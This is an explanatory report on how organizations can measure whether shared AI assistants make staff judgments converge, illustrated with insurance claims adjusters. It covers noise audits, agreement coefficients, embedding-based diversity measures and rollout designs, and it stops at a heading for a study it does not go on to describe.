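# Measuring whether AI assistants narrow the range of judgments in organizations

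## What it means for an organization's judgments to narrow

Many organizations divide one kind of decision among many people, such as claims adjusters at an insurer or peer reviewers at a journal. Many of these people now consult an AI assistant while they write, look for ideas or decide. The assistant is usually a large language model, a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that produces text in reply to a request. If everyone consults the same one, their answers may become more alike, even while each person's work improves. Researchers mostly call this homogenization or convergence, and this report calls it narrowing.

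An insurance adjuster might have to decide how much to pay for a storm-damaged roof, using the owner's photographs and a builder's estimate. No formula gives the amount, so the adjuster has to judge how old the roof was, whether the builder's price is fair, and how much of the damage was there before the storm. Before the company bought an AI assistant, two adjusters with the same file might have arrived at $9,000 and $14,000. Now every adjuster reads the assistant's summary of the file and its suggested payment before deciding, and the same two might arrive at $11,500 and $12,000. The company can't tell from these amounts alone whether both adjusters have become better at valuing roofs or are relying on the same opinion, which may be wrong.

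A *judgment* here is a person's answer, such as a score, an estimate, a critique or a hiring decision, to a question with no mechanical solution. The *case* is the thing judged, which in this example is the claim for the roof. Lawyers' distinction between rules and standards helps show where judgment begins. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives a speed limit of 45 miles per hour as an example of a rule, and a grocery store's duty to clean up a spill within a reasonable time as an example of a standard. Anyone can check whether a driver exceeded the limit, but deciding whether the store took a reasonable time requires judgment, and sensible people will differ.

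*Spread* is how much different people's judgments of the same case differ, by a stated measure. Narrowing is a fall in spread. For payments, the measure could be the average gap between two adjusters' figures, which fell from $5,000 to $500 in the example. The judgments must be of the same case because payments would also become more similar if a mild winter brought in only small, similar claims, even if no adjuster's judgment had changed.

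Nobody yet has a settled way to detect this narrowing across a whole population. In May 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a research agenda for its Anthropic Institute. One question in the agenda, under "group epistemology", is whether researchers can find ways to measure large-scale changes in beliefs, writing style and problem-solving that come from shared use of AI (Anthropic, 2026).

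### Four levels at which people can become alike

Two adjusters can resemble each other in their wording, as when their letters to the customer open with the same sentence. They can resemble each other in their ideas or claims, as when both raise the age of the roof and neither raises the builder's price. They can reach the same verdict, meaning that they pay the same sum. And they can make the same errors, overpaying or underpaying on the same files. Adjusters who are alike in one of these ways often differ in the others, so measuring only the easiest one, usually wording, is not enough to show that the rest are alike.

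Similarity in wording is an unreliable guide to similarity in ideas. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, notes that a model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially one meaning. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that models "say similar things in different words". They collected answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended questions and scored how alike the models were on 25 features. A score of 1 means that two different models' answers are as close as two answers from a single model, and 0 means that they are no closer than answers drawn at random from the whole collection. Overall meaning scored 0.905, overlap in exact phrases 0.341, and the way answers open 0.115. An insurer that compared only the phrasing of its adjusters' reports could miss most of this kind of similarity. It could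 also see agreement where there is none if the adjusters used a shared letter template, which makes reports look alike whatever the adjusters think.

Ideas and verdicts can also vary independently. Two adjusters may list the same considerations but weigh them differently and propose payments $5,000 apart. Or both may propose $11,500, though one deducted for age and the other for an inflated estimate. A manager who compared only the payments would then miss a useful disagreement about what to deduct for.

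Patel and colleagues studied verdicts directly by putting 25 questions about legally reasonable quantities to 26 models, twenty times each, and to 500 people. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal one. The spread of the "reasonable" answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were mostly the narrower set. For example, most models answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs. But models varied more than people on how many days the government may detain an immigrant in order to deport them. The typical distance from the middle answer was 60 days among models and 8 among people, and the middle answers themselves were 90 days and 10 days. So models' answers do not cluster on every question, and when they do, they may cluster around a different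 value from people's answers.

The step from verdicts to errors matters most for safety, and agreement is a poor guide to it. Suppose two adjusters decide whether to pay or refuse the same claims. Each is wrong on 10% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 82% of claims, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Now suppose an assistant cuts each adjuster's error rate to 5%, but the remaining errors fall on the same claims. The adjusters now agree on everything, and the share of claims on which both are wrong has risen from 1% to 5%. A different assistant might cut each error rate to 2% and leave the mistakes unrelated. Verdicts would narrow in this case too, with agreement rising to about 96%, but the share on which both are wrong would fall to 0.04%.

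Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. They derived it for two AI models that check the same false claims, but it holds for any two judges. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates at which the judges wrongly accept a false claim, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

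Suppose one adjuster lets through 10% of fraudulent claims and another lets through 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of fraudulent claims get past both. If the first adjuster also misses every claim the second misses, 5% get past both, ten times as many, even though each adjuster is as accurate as before. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors is enough to raise the figure from 0.5% to about 2.5%. A mistake that several judges make on the same case is a *shared error*, and none of them can correct the others.

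### How an assistant makes its users more alike

The process starts when one model gives many users similar answers. A language model builds its reply by predicting likely next words. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, argues that this favors common continuations over unusual ones. Forty adjusters who ask about the same roof will therefore tend to get similar replies.

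Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how strong the tendency is. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page, and had each of 25 models answer each request 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared the embeddings in pairs. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8, even with settings that let the models vary their output.

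How impressive is 0.8? Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes it look enormous. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this is too easy a comparison, because any two answers to one request share a topic and a vocabulary. They went back to answers from the original study and picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8 anyway. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request passed that mark roughly two to three times as often, so an effect survives, though a smaller one than the first comparison suggested. (The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale only.)

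Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas without using embeddings. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river. But people have made this comparison since Heraclitus, and without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's would be.

Human answers are what Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, supply, and their study also bears on an obvious remedy, which is to let staff use different assistants. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven separate developers. One test asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a fork, another for a chain of associated words, and the last for ten words as unrelated as possible. The researchers measured how far apart the members of each group were, with 0 meaning identical answers:

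| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

In *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (*PNAS Nexus*), Wenger and Kenett (2026) found that the models' individual answers were about as original as people's (0.711 against 0.696 on alternative uses). The narrowness appeared only when the researchers compared answers with one another. The models' answers were still less varied than people's (0.708 against 0.850) when the researchers kept only one-word answers to rule out a shared style of phrasing. Jiang and colleagues had already found that different models gave similar answers to everyday requests, with average similarities between models of 0.71 to 0.82.

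These tests are short and playful, and the models in them are now old. Newer evidence on the trend is mixed. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The distance between different providers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the alternative-uses test, but fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on real users' requests. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026 and found that each model's own answers had become more repetitive on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, while different models had moved further apart on 14 of 21. For an insurer whose adjusters all use one assistant, repetition within a model matters most, and the two-year trend is toward more of it.

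Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance, and the more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Buying a second assistant to check the first may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

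None of this narrows an organization's judgments until people take up what they read. Some will simply adopt the suggested sum. Others will *anchor* on it, which means that the figure they have seen pulls their own estimate toward it even when they intend to think for themselves. A simple model shows what anchoring does to a department. Call the sum an adjuster would have reached before seeing any output of the assistant the *unaided judgment*, and suppose that the final sum is

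$$\text{final} = (1-w)\times\text{unaided} + w\times\text{suggested}$$

where $w$ is the weight the adjuster gives to the assistant. If everyone sees nearly the same suggestion and $w$ is one half, the spread of final sums is half the spread of unaided ones. Nobody has copied anything. The suggestion's mistakes come along as well: if it is $1,500 too low, it drags every final sum down by $750, and comparing adjusters with one another will never reveal it.

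Real people trust the assistant to different degrees, and someone who dislikes it may move away from its figure. The size of $w$ therefore has to be measured in the organization's own staff, because no test of models can supply it. The limited research on people is mostly about writing and creative work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity. Sourati and colleagues suggest a reason besides copying: the cues around us affect which memories and ideas come to mind, and an assistant gives everyone the same cues. They add that people's writing then drifts toward the model's style, which makes common patterns even more common. Their review has direct evidence of this for language, but what it says about reasoning is largely a warning about what could happen.

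### Unwanted variation and useful variation

An insurance company might welcome a convergence in its adjusters' estimates. Two neighbors with identical roofs and identical damage should not receive $9,000 and $14,000 because different adjusters handled their claims. Unwanted variation between people who should have given the same answer to the same case is called *noise*. Here it is unfair to the neighbor who got less, and it costs the insurer money if the higher sum was the mistake. Reducing noise is a good reason to buy an assistant, but whether decisions also improve depends on how close the common answer is to the right one.

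The same company wants its employees' judgments to differ on other tasks, such as checking for fraud. Suppose that three employees read every large claim before the company pays it. One knows roofing and sees that the photographs show the wrong kind of tile. Another notices that the invoice is dated before the storm, and the third remembers the builder's name from a suspicious claim in the spring. The second and third readers are useful because they find what the first one missed. Scientific journals use several reviewers for much the same reason. If all three employees start from the same summary by the assistant, they may all report the invoice and miss the tiles and the builder.

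A measurement can establish the spread of judgments, but someone has to decide how much of it is noise. That decision can be contentious, especially when the question involves a standard on which people differ because of their experience or values. In a study of legal reasonableness, Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers to all 25 questions, taken together, were modestly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents than to those of everyone else. Staff who converged on such answers would be moving toward some people's idea of what is reasonable and away from other people's, and it would be hard to call that removing noise.

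For the insurer, this means setting different targets for different tasks. It may want its adjusters to pay similar sums for the same roof, but its fraud readers to report different problems in the same file. A single company-wide score for how similar people's work has become would combine the two, so an improvement in one could hide a loss in the other.

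## Choosing which judgments to record and how to measure their spread

An insurer's ordinary records won't show whether an assistant is narrowing the range of its adjusters' judgments. Each claim usually goes to one adjuster, so the files don't show what a colleague would have paid. To measure spread, the company needs several adjusters to judge the same claim without consulting one another.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his coauthors call this exercise a *noise audit*, and they describe audits at two financial firms in *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016). Managers at each firm wrote several realistic case files. About 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other spent around half a day setting dollar amounts for two to four of the files, as they normally would. They all worked on the same day so that news of the cases couldn't spread, and the organizers didn't tell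 them that the study was about consistency.

The researchers then asked how far apart two randomly chosen employees were. For a pair who assess the same case at $a$ and $b$, the *noise index* is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{(a+b)/2}$$

Assessments of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 and average $800, so the index is 50%. The index for a case is the average over all pairs of employees. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the averages were 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Employees with five or more years on the job disagreed about as much as everyone else. A later book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, also called *Noise*, covers an audit at an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference there was 55% between underwriters, who price policies, and 43% between claims adjusters.

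An organization can calculate the index without knowing the correct amount, so an audit is practical even where the right answer emerges years later or never. But an audit measures only noise, and an assistant can change both noise and bias, which is the average error. Both contribute to error. As Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the average squared error of a set of judgments equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise.

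### Unaided judgments and a baseline

The company can measure the assistant's effect by asking adjusters for one estimate before they see its output and another afterward. Suppose that five adjusters value a flooded kitchen, in hundreds of dollars, at 80, 90, 105, 120 and 125. They then read the assistant's suggestion of 111 and revise their estimates to 106, 108, 110, 112 and 114, in the same order. The adjuster who started at 80 was 31 below the suggestion and moved 26 toward it, giving the assistant a weight $w$ of 26/31, or 0.84. The other four weights lie between 0.79 and 0.89. Without the first estimates, the company could not tell whether the assistant had produced the agreement or the kitchen was easy to value.

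Asking for two figures takes time, and people may be less willing to change a figure once they have written it down. The company can ask for unaided figures on only a sample of claims. To see whether the extra step changes adjusters' answers, it can let some of them use the assistant as usual.

It also needs an audit from before the rollout. After a year of using the assistant, adjusters may have learned its way of valuing kitchens, so that even their unaided figures are closer together than before, and nobody can then measure the earlier spread. The later audit should use new files of about the same difficulty, because adjusters may remember the old ones. One way to check the difficulty is to prepare both sets at the start and have some of the staff try each.

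For every judgment, the company should keep the case, the date, a code for the person, both figures, the person's reasons, and the assistant's exact output and version. The code lets the company separate two sources of spread. One adjuster may pay more than a colleague on every claim, which Kahneman calls *level noise*. Or two adjusters may pay the same on average, but one is more generous about old roofs and the other about flooded kitchens, which is *pattern noise*. An assistant that supplies standard prices might remove the level noise but leave the pattern noise unchanged.

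Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, separated these sources in 239,521 ratings from H1 Connect, a website where invited specialists rate published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. They used a multilevel model, which divides the variance of the ratings (the average squared distance from their mean) among its possible sources. Differences in the specialists' general severity accounted for 26% of the variance, and differences between the papers for 18%. They then fitted a fuller model with separate weights for each specialist on six qualities of a paper, which they derived from tags the specialists had attached, such as "new finding" or "technical advance". In this model, the individual weights accounted for 49.5% of the variance, severity for 11.5%, and papers and journals together for 7%.

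When Ward and colleagues shuffled the qualities at random among the ratings, the share for individual weights fell to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility alone can't explain the original share. But the person who rated a paper also chose its tags, so some of that share may come from differences in how specialists describe papers. The specialists also chose which papers to rate, and the lowest grade was "good", which left less variance for the papers to explain. The same specialists might look much more consistent if they had to rate a mix of good and bad papers.

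### Measuring the spread of numbers

The simplest measure for the kitchen claim is the standard deviation within the case. If $n$ adjusters give figures $x_1$ to $x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

This falls from 17.1 for the unaided figures to 2.8 for the final ones. (Many programs divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which gives 19.2 and 3.2. Either version works if the company uses the same one throughout.) The noise index falls from 23% to 4%. To summarize an audit with many claims, the company can calculate the variance for each claim and average the variances.

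The mean of the five figures also rose, from 104 to 110, which the standard deviation does not show. If the repair costs 95, the adjusters now agree on a worse answer. The standard deviation also grows with the size of the claim, because a 10% difference is much larger in dollars on a warehouse than on a kitchen. An audit with more warehouses would therefore look noisier. The noise index avoids this problem, as does dividing each standard deviation by the mean for that claim.

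Five people also give only a rough estimate of the spread in a whole department. If adjusters' figures follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 19.2 among five of them is compatible with a true value from about 11 to 55. A drop as steep as the one in the example would still stand out, but one from 17 to 12 between two different groups of five could easily be chance.

Researchers who study consistency often report an agreement coefficient instead, a single number that is usually between 0 and 1. The *intraclass correlation* compares differences between cases with differences between judges of the same case. In its basic form, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, trace to the statistician Ronald Fisher, it is

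$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the cases' true values and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the judgments around them. In an audit where $k$ people judge every case, the estimate of the intraclass correlation is $(M_b-M_w)/(M_b+(k-1)M_w)$, where $M_b$ is $k$ times the variance of the case averages and $M_w$ is the average variance within a case. Both are sample variances, which divide by one less than the number of values.

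A high coefficient means that the judges can tell the cases apart, which is useful to know about a medical test or an exam, but it is a poor measure of narrowing. Suppose the variance is 400 between claims and 100 within them, so the coefficient is 400/500, or 0.8. Then a bad assistant suggests the same middling sum for every claim, and every adjuster moves halfway toward it. All the distances halve, so the variances fall to 100 and 25, and the coefficient is still 0.8. The adjusters now disagree half as much, and their estimates for large and small losses are also half as far apart. The company would notice both changes if it looked at the variances separately.

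The coefficient can also rise when no judge has changed. If the next audit includes some very expensive claims and the variance between claims grows to 1,900, the coefficient becomes 0.95 even though the judges disagree as much as before. The brain-imaging study *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* similarly notes that researchers could raise the coefficient by choosing participants whose ages differ more, without improving the scanner.

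Versions of the coefficient also differ in how they treat level noise. If one adjuster always pays exactly 20 more than another, on claims with a variance of 400, the *consistency* version gives 1 because it ignores constant differences, while the *absolute agreement* version gives 0.67. The insurer should care about absolute agreement, because the customer receives a sum of money rather than a place in a ranking. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating these two versions and the basic one. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some judges are systematically more generous than others.

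*Krippendorff's alpha* handles decisions as well as numbers, and it works when different cases have different numbers of judges. Its formula is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between people who judged the same case, and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect after dealing the same judgments out to the cases at random. For a choice between paying and refusing, disagreement is the share of pairs that differ. For sums of money it is the average squared difference, and alpha then comes out close to the basic intraclass correlation, with the same drawbacks.

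With decisions, alpha can fall while people become more alike. Suppose two adjusters each decide the same 100 claims. They both pay 45, both refuse 45 and disagree on 10, so they agree on 90% and alpha is 0.80. With an assistant that favors paying, they both pay 94 and disagree on 6. Agreement has risen to 94%, but alpha has dropped to about zero, because the adjusters now refuse so few claims that they would agree about as often if their decisions were assigned to claims at random. A manager who tracked only alpha would wrongly conclude that the assistant had made the adjusters inconsistent.

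### Measuring the spread of texts

A fraud reader's judgment is a written report, so there is nothing to average until someone turns the text into numbers. The usual way is to convert each report into an embedding. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Several measures of a whole set of texts start from it.

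*Mean pairwise similarity* is the average cosine over all pairs of texts. *Similarity to the centroid* is the average similarity between each text and the mean embedding of the others; subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. A *minimum spanning tree* connects all $n$ texts with the $n-1$ links that give the smallest total length, where the distance between two texts is 1 minus their cosine. The measure is the average link length, and shorter links mean less variety. The *share of unique ideas* is the number of different ideas divided by the number collected, once someone has decided which ones are the same.

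The *Vendi score* estimates how many effectively different texts a set contains. One puts the similarities of all pairs into a square table, divides every entry by $n$, and finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$. These add up to 1 and show how the set divides among separate directions of meaning. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

Four completely different reports have four eigenvalues of 1/4 and score 4. Two pairs of identical reports have two eigenvalues of 1/2 and score 2.

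The following invented sets of four fraud reports show how the measures differ:

| Measure | Four unrelated reports | Two identical pairs | Four reports, every pair one-third similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Similarity to the centroid | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average link in the spanning tree | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Share of unique ideas (one idea per report) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
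| Vendi score | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

An insurer would much prefer the last set to the identical pairs, where two of the four readers contributed nothing new. Mean pairwise similarity and similarity to the centroid are the same for both sets, but the other measures differ.

In practice, embeddings rarely have similarities near zero, which makes the Vendi score harder to interpret. Four reports that each described a different sign of fraud would score only 2.2 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7, about the median that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. The score is useful for comparing sets of equal size with the same embedding model, but not as a literal count of ideas.

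### Applying several measures to the same ideas

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tested whether the choice of measure changes the conclusion. They compared 200 product ideas that MBA students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with 200 from GPT-4, which produced half of its ideas after seeing six successful examples. All the ideas were for products that college students might buy for under $50. They then reanalyzed data from three earlier studies, for a total of five datasets and 16 comparisons between human and AI ideas. Most of the AI ideas came straight from a model, so the study shows more about what an assistant offers its users than about what they do with it.

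All 16 comparisons found less variety in the AI ideas, whether the researchers used mean pairwise similarity, similarity to the centroid or the spanning tree. The results for their own product ideas were:

| Measure | Students | GPT-4 without examples | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |
| Similarity to the centroid | 0.466 | 0.650 | 0.639 |
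| Average link in the spanning tree | 0.481 | 0.336 | 0.311 |

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the first two measures are almost the same measure. If mean pairwise similarity is $\bar{s}$ and all embeddings have length 1, the average similarity to the centroid is very nearly

$$\frac{\bar{s}}{\sqrt{\bar{s}+(1-\bar{s})/(n-1)}}$$

and in a large set this is close to the square root of $\bar{s}$. For the students the formula gives 0.466, exactly the published figure. For GPT-4 it gives 0.639 without examples and 0.650 with them, which are the published figures in the opposite order. Two entries in the study's table have probably changed places. If so, the only apparent disagreement about which GPT-4 set was narrower disappears.

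The spanning tree adds information that the pairwise average lacks. In one of the earlier studies, 42 Dutch students and GPT-3, a model from 2020, suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. Mean pairwise similarity was only slightly higher for GPT-3 (0.190 against 0.172), but the average link in the tree was 38% shorter (0.230 against 0.371). GPT-3's ideas probably covered almost as broad a range as the students' but included many more near-copies. Near-copies are the main worry in fraud reports, so an insurer that calculated only the pairwise average could miss most of the narrowing.

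How the researchers collected the ideas mattered as much as how they measured them. The mean pairwise similarity of 100 ideas taken from long lists by GPT-4o, a later model, was 0.32. When they opened a new session for each idea, it was 0.55. Within one list, the model can avoid what it has already suggested, but across separate sessions it keeps producing similar ideas. Forty adjusters who each open their own chat are also using separate sessions, so a company that tests its assistant by asking for one long list will underestimate how similar the assistant's suggestions to staff are.

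### What else can change the scores

The share of unique ideas depends heavily on how many ideas one compares. Suppose readers might report any of 100 signs of fraud, all equally likely. Ten reports with one sign each would contain about 9.6 different signs on average, a share of 96%. The expected share is 63% for 100 reports and 20% for 500, although the readers are just as varied. An assistant that made staff write more reports would therefore seem to reduce variety. To avoid this, the company can repeatedly draw the same number of ideas at random from each period and average the results. Links in a spanning tree also get shorter as a set grows, because each new text has more neighbors. Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar effect when they increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, as the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea fell from 0.546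 to 0.478.

Large sets also make weak evidence look strong. Fifty reports form 1,225 pairs, and one unusual report affects 49 of them, so a statistical test that treats pairs as independent observations will find differences that are only due to chance. Terwiesch and colleagues averaged over pairs and counted each idea as one observation, which is better but still overstates the evidence. In one dataset, this gave a difference 116 times its standard error. The analysis counted 3,491 ideas, but 151 people wrote all the human ideas and a single model wrote the rest. When the researchers combined the five datasets and allowed the effect to vary between them, the difference was 3.4 times its standard error. Mean similarity was 0.09 higher for AI ideas, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.14.

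It is safer to treat each person as the unit of analysis. To compare adjusters who had the assistant with those who didn't, analysts can shuffle the labels "with" and "without" among the adjusters thousands of times, recalculate the difference between the groups each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real difference. If the audit used only a few claims, the result may still apply only to those claims.

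Length and style affect embeddings too. Terwiesch and colleagues checked this by having a language model rewrite all 400 product ideas in one standard style, keeping each description within five words of its original length. The gap between the students and GPT-4 shrank by 20% for one GPT-4 set and 10% for the other, so most of it came from what the ideas were about. An insurer can't assume the same for its own reports, especially if it introduced a new template in the same month as the assistant. It should delete the template's fixed sentences before calculating anything, and compare reports of similar length.

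The mix of topics can mislead with texts as it can with payments. For example, reports may look more alike in a month when a storm brings many roof claims. The remedy is again to compare only reports on the same claim and then average over claims. It also helps to measure how similar reports on different roofs are, since that much similarity comes from the subject alone.

Another option is to score each text on named qualities and follow the variance of the scores. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, did this with 1,375 student essays. They had GPT-5-mini revise every essay in response to three different prompts. A larger model, GPT-5, then scored the originals and revisions from 1 to 5 on five aspects of their structure. For each aspect, the researchers calculated

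$$1-\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{revised}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{original}}}$$

which is positive when the scores have narrowed and negative when they have spread out. For the five adjusters and the flooded kitchen, it would be 0.97.

The revisions made the essays more alike in some ways and more varied in others. Variance in how well the parts of an essay connected fell by 68% to 78%, depending on the prompt, while variance in the number of viewpoints rose by 4% to 46%. Variance in depth of argument fell by about half with prompts simply to improve or rewrite the essay, but rose by 89% with a prompt to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments. That last prompt also lengthened the average essay from 3,173 characters to 5,111, so a comparison of embeddings would have mixed up differences in structure and length.

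These scores don't show whether the essays make the same points, since two essays can be equally well connected and argue opposite sides. Much of the narrowing also came from improvement in the less connected essays. With the simplest prompt, the least connected third rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, while the most connected third rose only from 3.49 to 4.12. No student took part in the revision, so none could reject the model's changes.

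Even within this study, a result could reverse depending on the essay's subject. The researchers also scored how often writers moved between general claims and concrete examples. Revision made essays about car-free cities more varied on this score and essays about the Electoral College slightly less varied, but the combined figures show only an increase. An insurer that pooled roof claims with kitchen flood claims could likewise miss narrowing in one of them.

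## Comparing teams with and without the assistant

Suppose the insurer repeats its audit a year after introducing the assistant, and the standard deviation of adjusters' figures for the same claim has fallen from $1,700 to $900. The assistant may be the reason, but the company may also have issued a new list of repair prices that year, or the adjusters with the most unusual figures may have retired. To work out how much the assistant contributed, the company has to estimate what the spread would have been without it, usually by looking at similar adjusters who don't have it yet.

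### Why whole teams should get the assistant

Comparing adjusters who have the assistant with adjusters who don't can understate its effect, because adjusters influence one another. Someone without the assistant may hear from a colleague that its estimate for a flooded kitchen is usually around $11,000, and start from that figure too. The spread of estimates would then fall among adjusters without the assistant as well.

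Teams in which only some people use the assistant cause another problem, because spread is measured across the whole group. Suppose that adjusters without the assistant value a claim at 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 17, and adjusters with it value the same claim at 130 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. In a team split evenly between the two, the standard deviation is 19.5. The team's judgments vary more than if nobody used the assistant, even though the adjusters who use it nearly agree.

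It is better to give the assistant to whole teams and measure the spread in each. The sample size is then the number of teams, not the number of adjusters. If the company randomly chooses three of its six teams, there are 20 possible selections. Even if the three chosen teams end up with the lowest spreads, there was a 1 in 20 chance of that happening if the assistant had no effect. With four of eight teams, the chance is 1 in 70.

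The company should also calculate the spread across all the adjusters who have the assistant, because offices often have different habits. One may be generous with roof claims and another with kitchen claims. An assistant could remove those differences without changing the spread inside any office, and an analysis that only measured the spread within each office would miss it.

### Four ways to introduce the assistant

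Choosing by lot which teams get the assistant gives the most trustworthy answer, because a team's enthusiasm or backlog of claims can't affect the choice. With few teams, though, the draw may still put the most consistent ones in one group. The company can reduce this risk by pairing similar teams, drawing lots within each pair, and auditing every team beforehand. It also has to withhold the assistant from half the teams until the trial ends, which their managers may resent.

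Many companies already introduce software one region at a time. In a *staggered rollout* like this, the regions still waiting serve as the comparison, and the only extra cost is the audits. But someone chooses the order, which can bias the comparison. If the first region got the assistant because its manager was already trying to make payments more consistent, the spread of its payments might have fallen anyway.

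A *stepped wedge* is a staggered rollout in random order. For example, two of eight teams might start each quarter until all of them have the assistant. Managers are more likely to accept this than a permanent comparison group, because every team eventually gets the assistant. But this example needs five audits, one at the start and one after each step, and the comparison group shrinks until no teams are left. Only the later audits include teams with long experience of the assistant, so an analyst can easily confuse the effect of experience with other changes over time.

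The cheapest option is to compare the same people before and after they get the assistant. This rules out differences between people as an explanation for the result, but not other changes over the same period, such as a new price list. If every team got the assistant on the same day, this may be the only comparison available. A long series of earlier measurements, covered in the next section, makes it more convincing.

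### Difference-in-differences

With a staggered rollout, the insurer might find the following spreads:

| Teams | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 17 | 9 | −8 |
| Still waiting | 17 | 15 | −2 |

Something other than the assistant, perhaps the price list, reduced the spread by 2 in the waiting teams. If it did the same in the others, the assistant accounts for the rest:

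$$(9-17)-(15-17)=-6$$

This method is called *difference-in-differences*. It relies on the assumption that, without the assistant, the spread in the teams that got it would have changed by as much as it did in the waiting teams. This is called the *parallel-trends assumption*, and it doesn't require the two groups to start with the same spread.

The company can't observe what would have happened without the assistant, but if it has several audits from before the rollout, it can check whether the groups moved together then. It can also pretend that the rollout happened at one of those earlier audits and repeat the calculation, which should give an effect near zero. Both checks will miss a modest difference in trend if the audits are few and noisy, and neither can detect an event that coincided with the rollout, such as a course on valuing roofs that only the first offices attended.

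When the groups start at different levels, the estimated effect depends on whether change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose the spread in the waiting teams fell from 10 to 9, a fall of 1, or 10%. Without the assistant, the spread in the other teams would have fallen from 17 to 16 on the absolute scale, or to 15.3 on the percentage scale. If it actually fell to 9, the estimated effect is either −7 or −6.3. The company should choose the scale before it sees the results.

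It should also work out how uncertain the estimate is. If there are four teams in each group and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{4}+\frac{3^2}{4}}\approx 2.1$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to −1. The assistant has probably narrowed the judgments, but by how much is still very unclear.

### The Change.org study

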